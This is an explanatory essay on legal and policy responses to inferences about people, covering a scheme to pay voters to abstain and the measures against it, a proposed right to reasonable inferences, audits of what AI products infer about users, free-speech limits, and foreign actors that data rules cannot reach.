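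The state's privacy act probably doesn't apply to this consultant. It covers businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 residents a year, or 25,000 if they also make money by selling data. A larger firm would have to let people opt out of some uses, but it wouldn't need consent to guess their party. It would generally need consent to have the model guess their religion, for example by flagging Nora as Jewish. The consultant would clearly break the law only by misusing the list, for example by paying or threatening the people on it.

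### Removing the means of checking

Sønderholm and colleagues propose three measures against the scheme in which a rich buyer pays opponents not to vote, none of which restricts inference. States could make early voting easier by lengthening the period and letting everyone vote early without applying. Every state could give workers time off to vote, preferably paid by their employers, since people are less likely to take it if they lose wages. States could also remove people's voting history from the voter file, or abolish the public file, so that the buyer would have no cheap way to check who had abstained.

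The philosophers consider how a buyer might get around this last measure. Supervisors could watch the workers on election day, but that would be expensive. The buyer could require a tracking app, but a worker could give the phone to a friend and go to vote. An ankle tag would be harder to evade, but few people would agree to wear one for a day of collecting litter.

Removing voting history would also stop groups from sending voters a report card on their turnout, and it would make campaigns' turnout scores less accurate. The main drawback is that elections would be less transparent, since citizens couldn't check, for example, whether someone had voted in a dead neighbour's name. A state could let people inspect the history at an election office without copying it, as Illinois does with its statewide list, but this would slow bulk checks by honest auditors as well as by vote buyers. Giving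 the history only to campaigns would be worse, since a vote buyer could work through a campaign.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, legal scholars at Oxford, proposed a more general remedy in their 2019 article *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argued that European law protected inferences less well than the data people provide, partly because courts had been reluctant to let people challenge an organisation's assessment of them. The right they proposed would cover high-risk inferences, those that are hard to verify, are used in important decisions, and either invade privacy or damage a reputation.

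Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge the result. In the case of Mary, the tenant whose landlord bought a prediction of how she had voted, the reliability test would expose the company's mistake if it had ignored that she lived among devout Catholics. Even a perfect prediction should fail the relevance test, because how a tenant votes has no bearing on whether she pays the rent.

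The right depends on people knowing that an inference exists, and Mary's landlord would not want to tell her. A regulator therefore could not wait for complaints and would have to inspect the companies that sell such reports. The reliability test could also encourage companies to collect more data, since that often makes their guesses more accurate. Wachter and Mittelstadt's other two tests matter most in that case, but they require judgements about what is acceptable, and a court and a campaign may disagree.

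### Regulating the capacity to infer

Ogbogu wants regulators to look at what a model can infer, as well as what a company stores. Organisations that deploy large models would have to audit the models' ability to infer traits such as health, income and politics from ordinary conversations. They would also publish risk assessments that independent reviewers could check. This would shift the work of protecting privacy away from users, who can't foresee what a model will infer from a complaint about traffic.

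Auditing products would be more useful than auditing models. An audit could check, for instance, whether a chatbot records guesses about its users, or whether a recruitment tool estimates which applicants are pregnant. This is somewhat like the EU's advertising regulation, which requires those who target political adverts to assess the risks every year and publish the results. Regulators would probably learn little from auditing a model itself, because every capable model would fail. A model that knows what a hook turn is can answer a tourist's question about driving in Melbourne, and can also guess where a commuter who mentions one lives. Nobody has shown how to remove the second ability and keep the first. Anyone can also run an open-weight model without being audited.

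### Free speech, research and journalism

In the United States, a ban on inference would face a constitutional challenge. Vermont once barred pharmacies from selling records of each doctor's prescriptions for use in marketing, but allowed other uses. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down and treated the creation and sharing of information as speech. A law that forbade campaigns to guess voters' parties but let pollsters do so would have the same weakness, and courts protect political speech more strongly than drug marketing. But an Illinois judge let a privacy lawsuit against Clearview go ahead despite the company's claim that it had a free-speech right to analyse people's faces. Laws that restrict what people do with a guess, such as refusing someone a flat, would be easier to defend.

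Journalists also rely on inference, and a reporter who unmasks an anonymous account often uses the same tools as a stalker. EU countries must make exceptions for journalism, and the GDPR allows research on sensitive data if there are safeguards. Without such exceptions, the researchers who first measured how well GPT-4 could profile Reddit users might have broken the law. But these exceptions can also be abused, and academics are not always trustworthy with data. Aleksandr Kogan, whose quiz app supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, was an academic at the University of Cambridge.

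### Actors beyond the law's reach

Rules work best against organisations that regulators can find and that have something to lose. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview more than €90 million in total, but the American company maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it. The advertising regulation bars most foreign sponsors from buying political adverts in the three months before an election. It relies on sponsors to declare who they are, which a foreign intelligence service that profiles voters and argues with them through fake accounts won't do. Publishers have to demand a correction only when a declaration is plainly wrong.

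A platform can still delete the accounts if it finds them, and a broker can refuse to sell the data. Voter files and old posts are harder to control because so many copies exist. Strict rules may therefore restrain a local party more than a hostile government. This gives legislators a reason to limit what data anyone can obtain, as well as what law-abiding campaigns may do with it.
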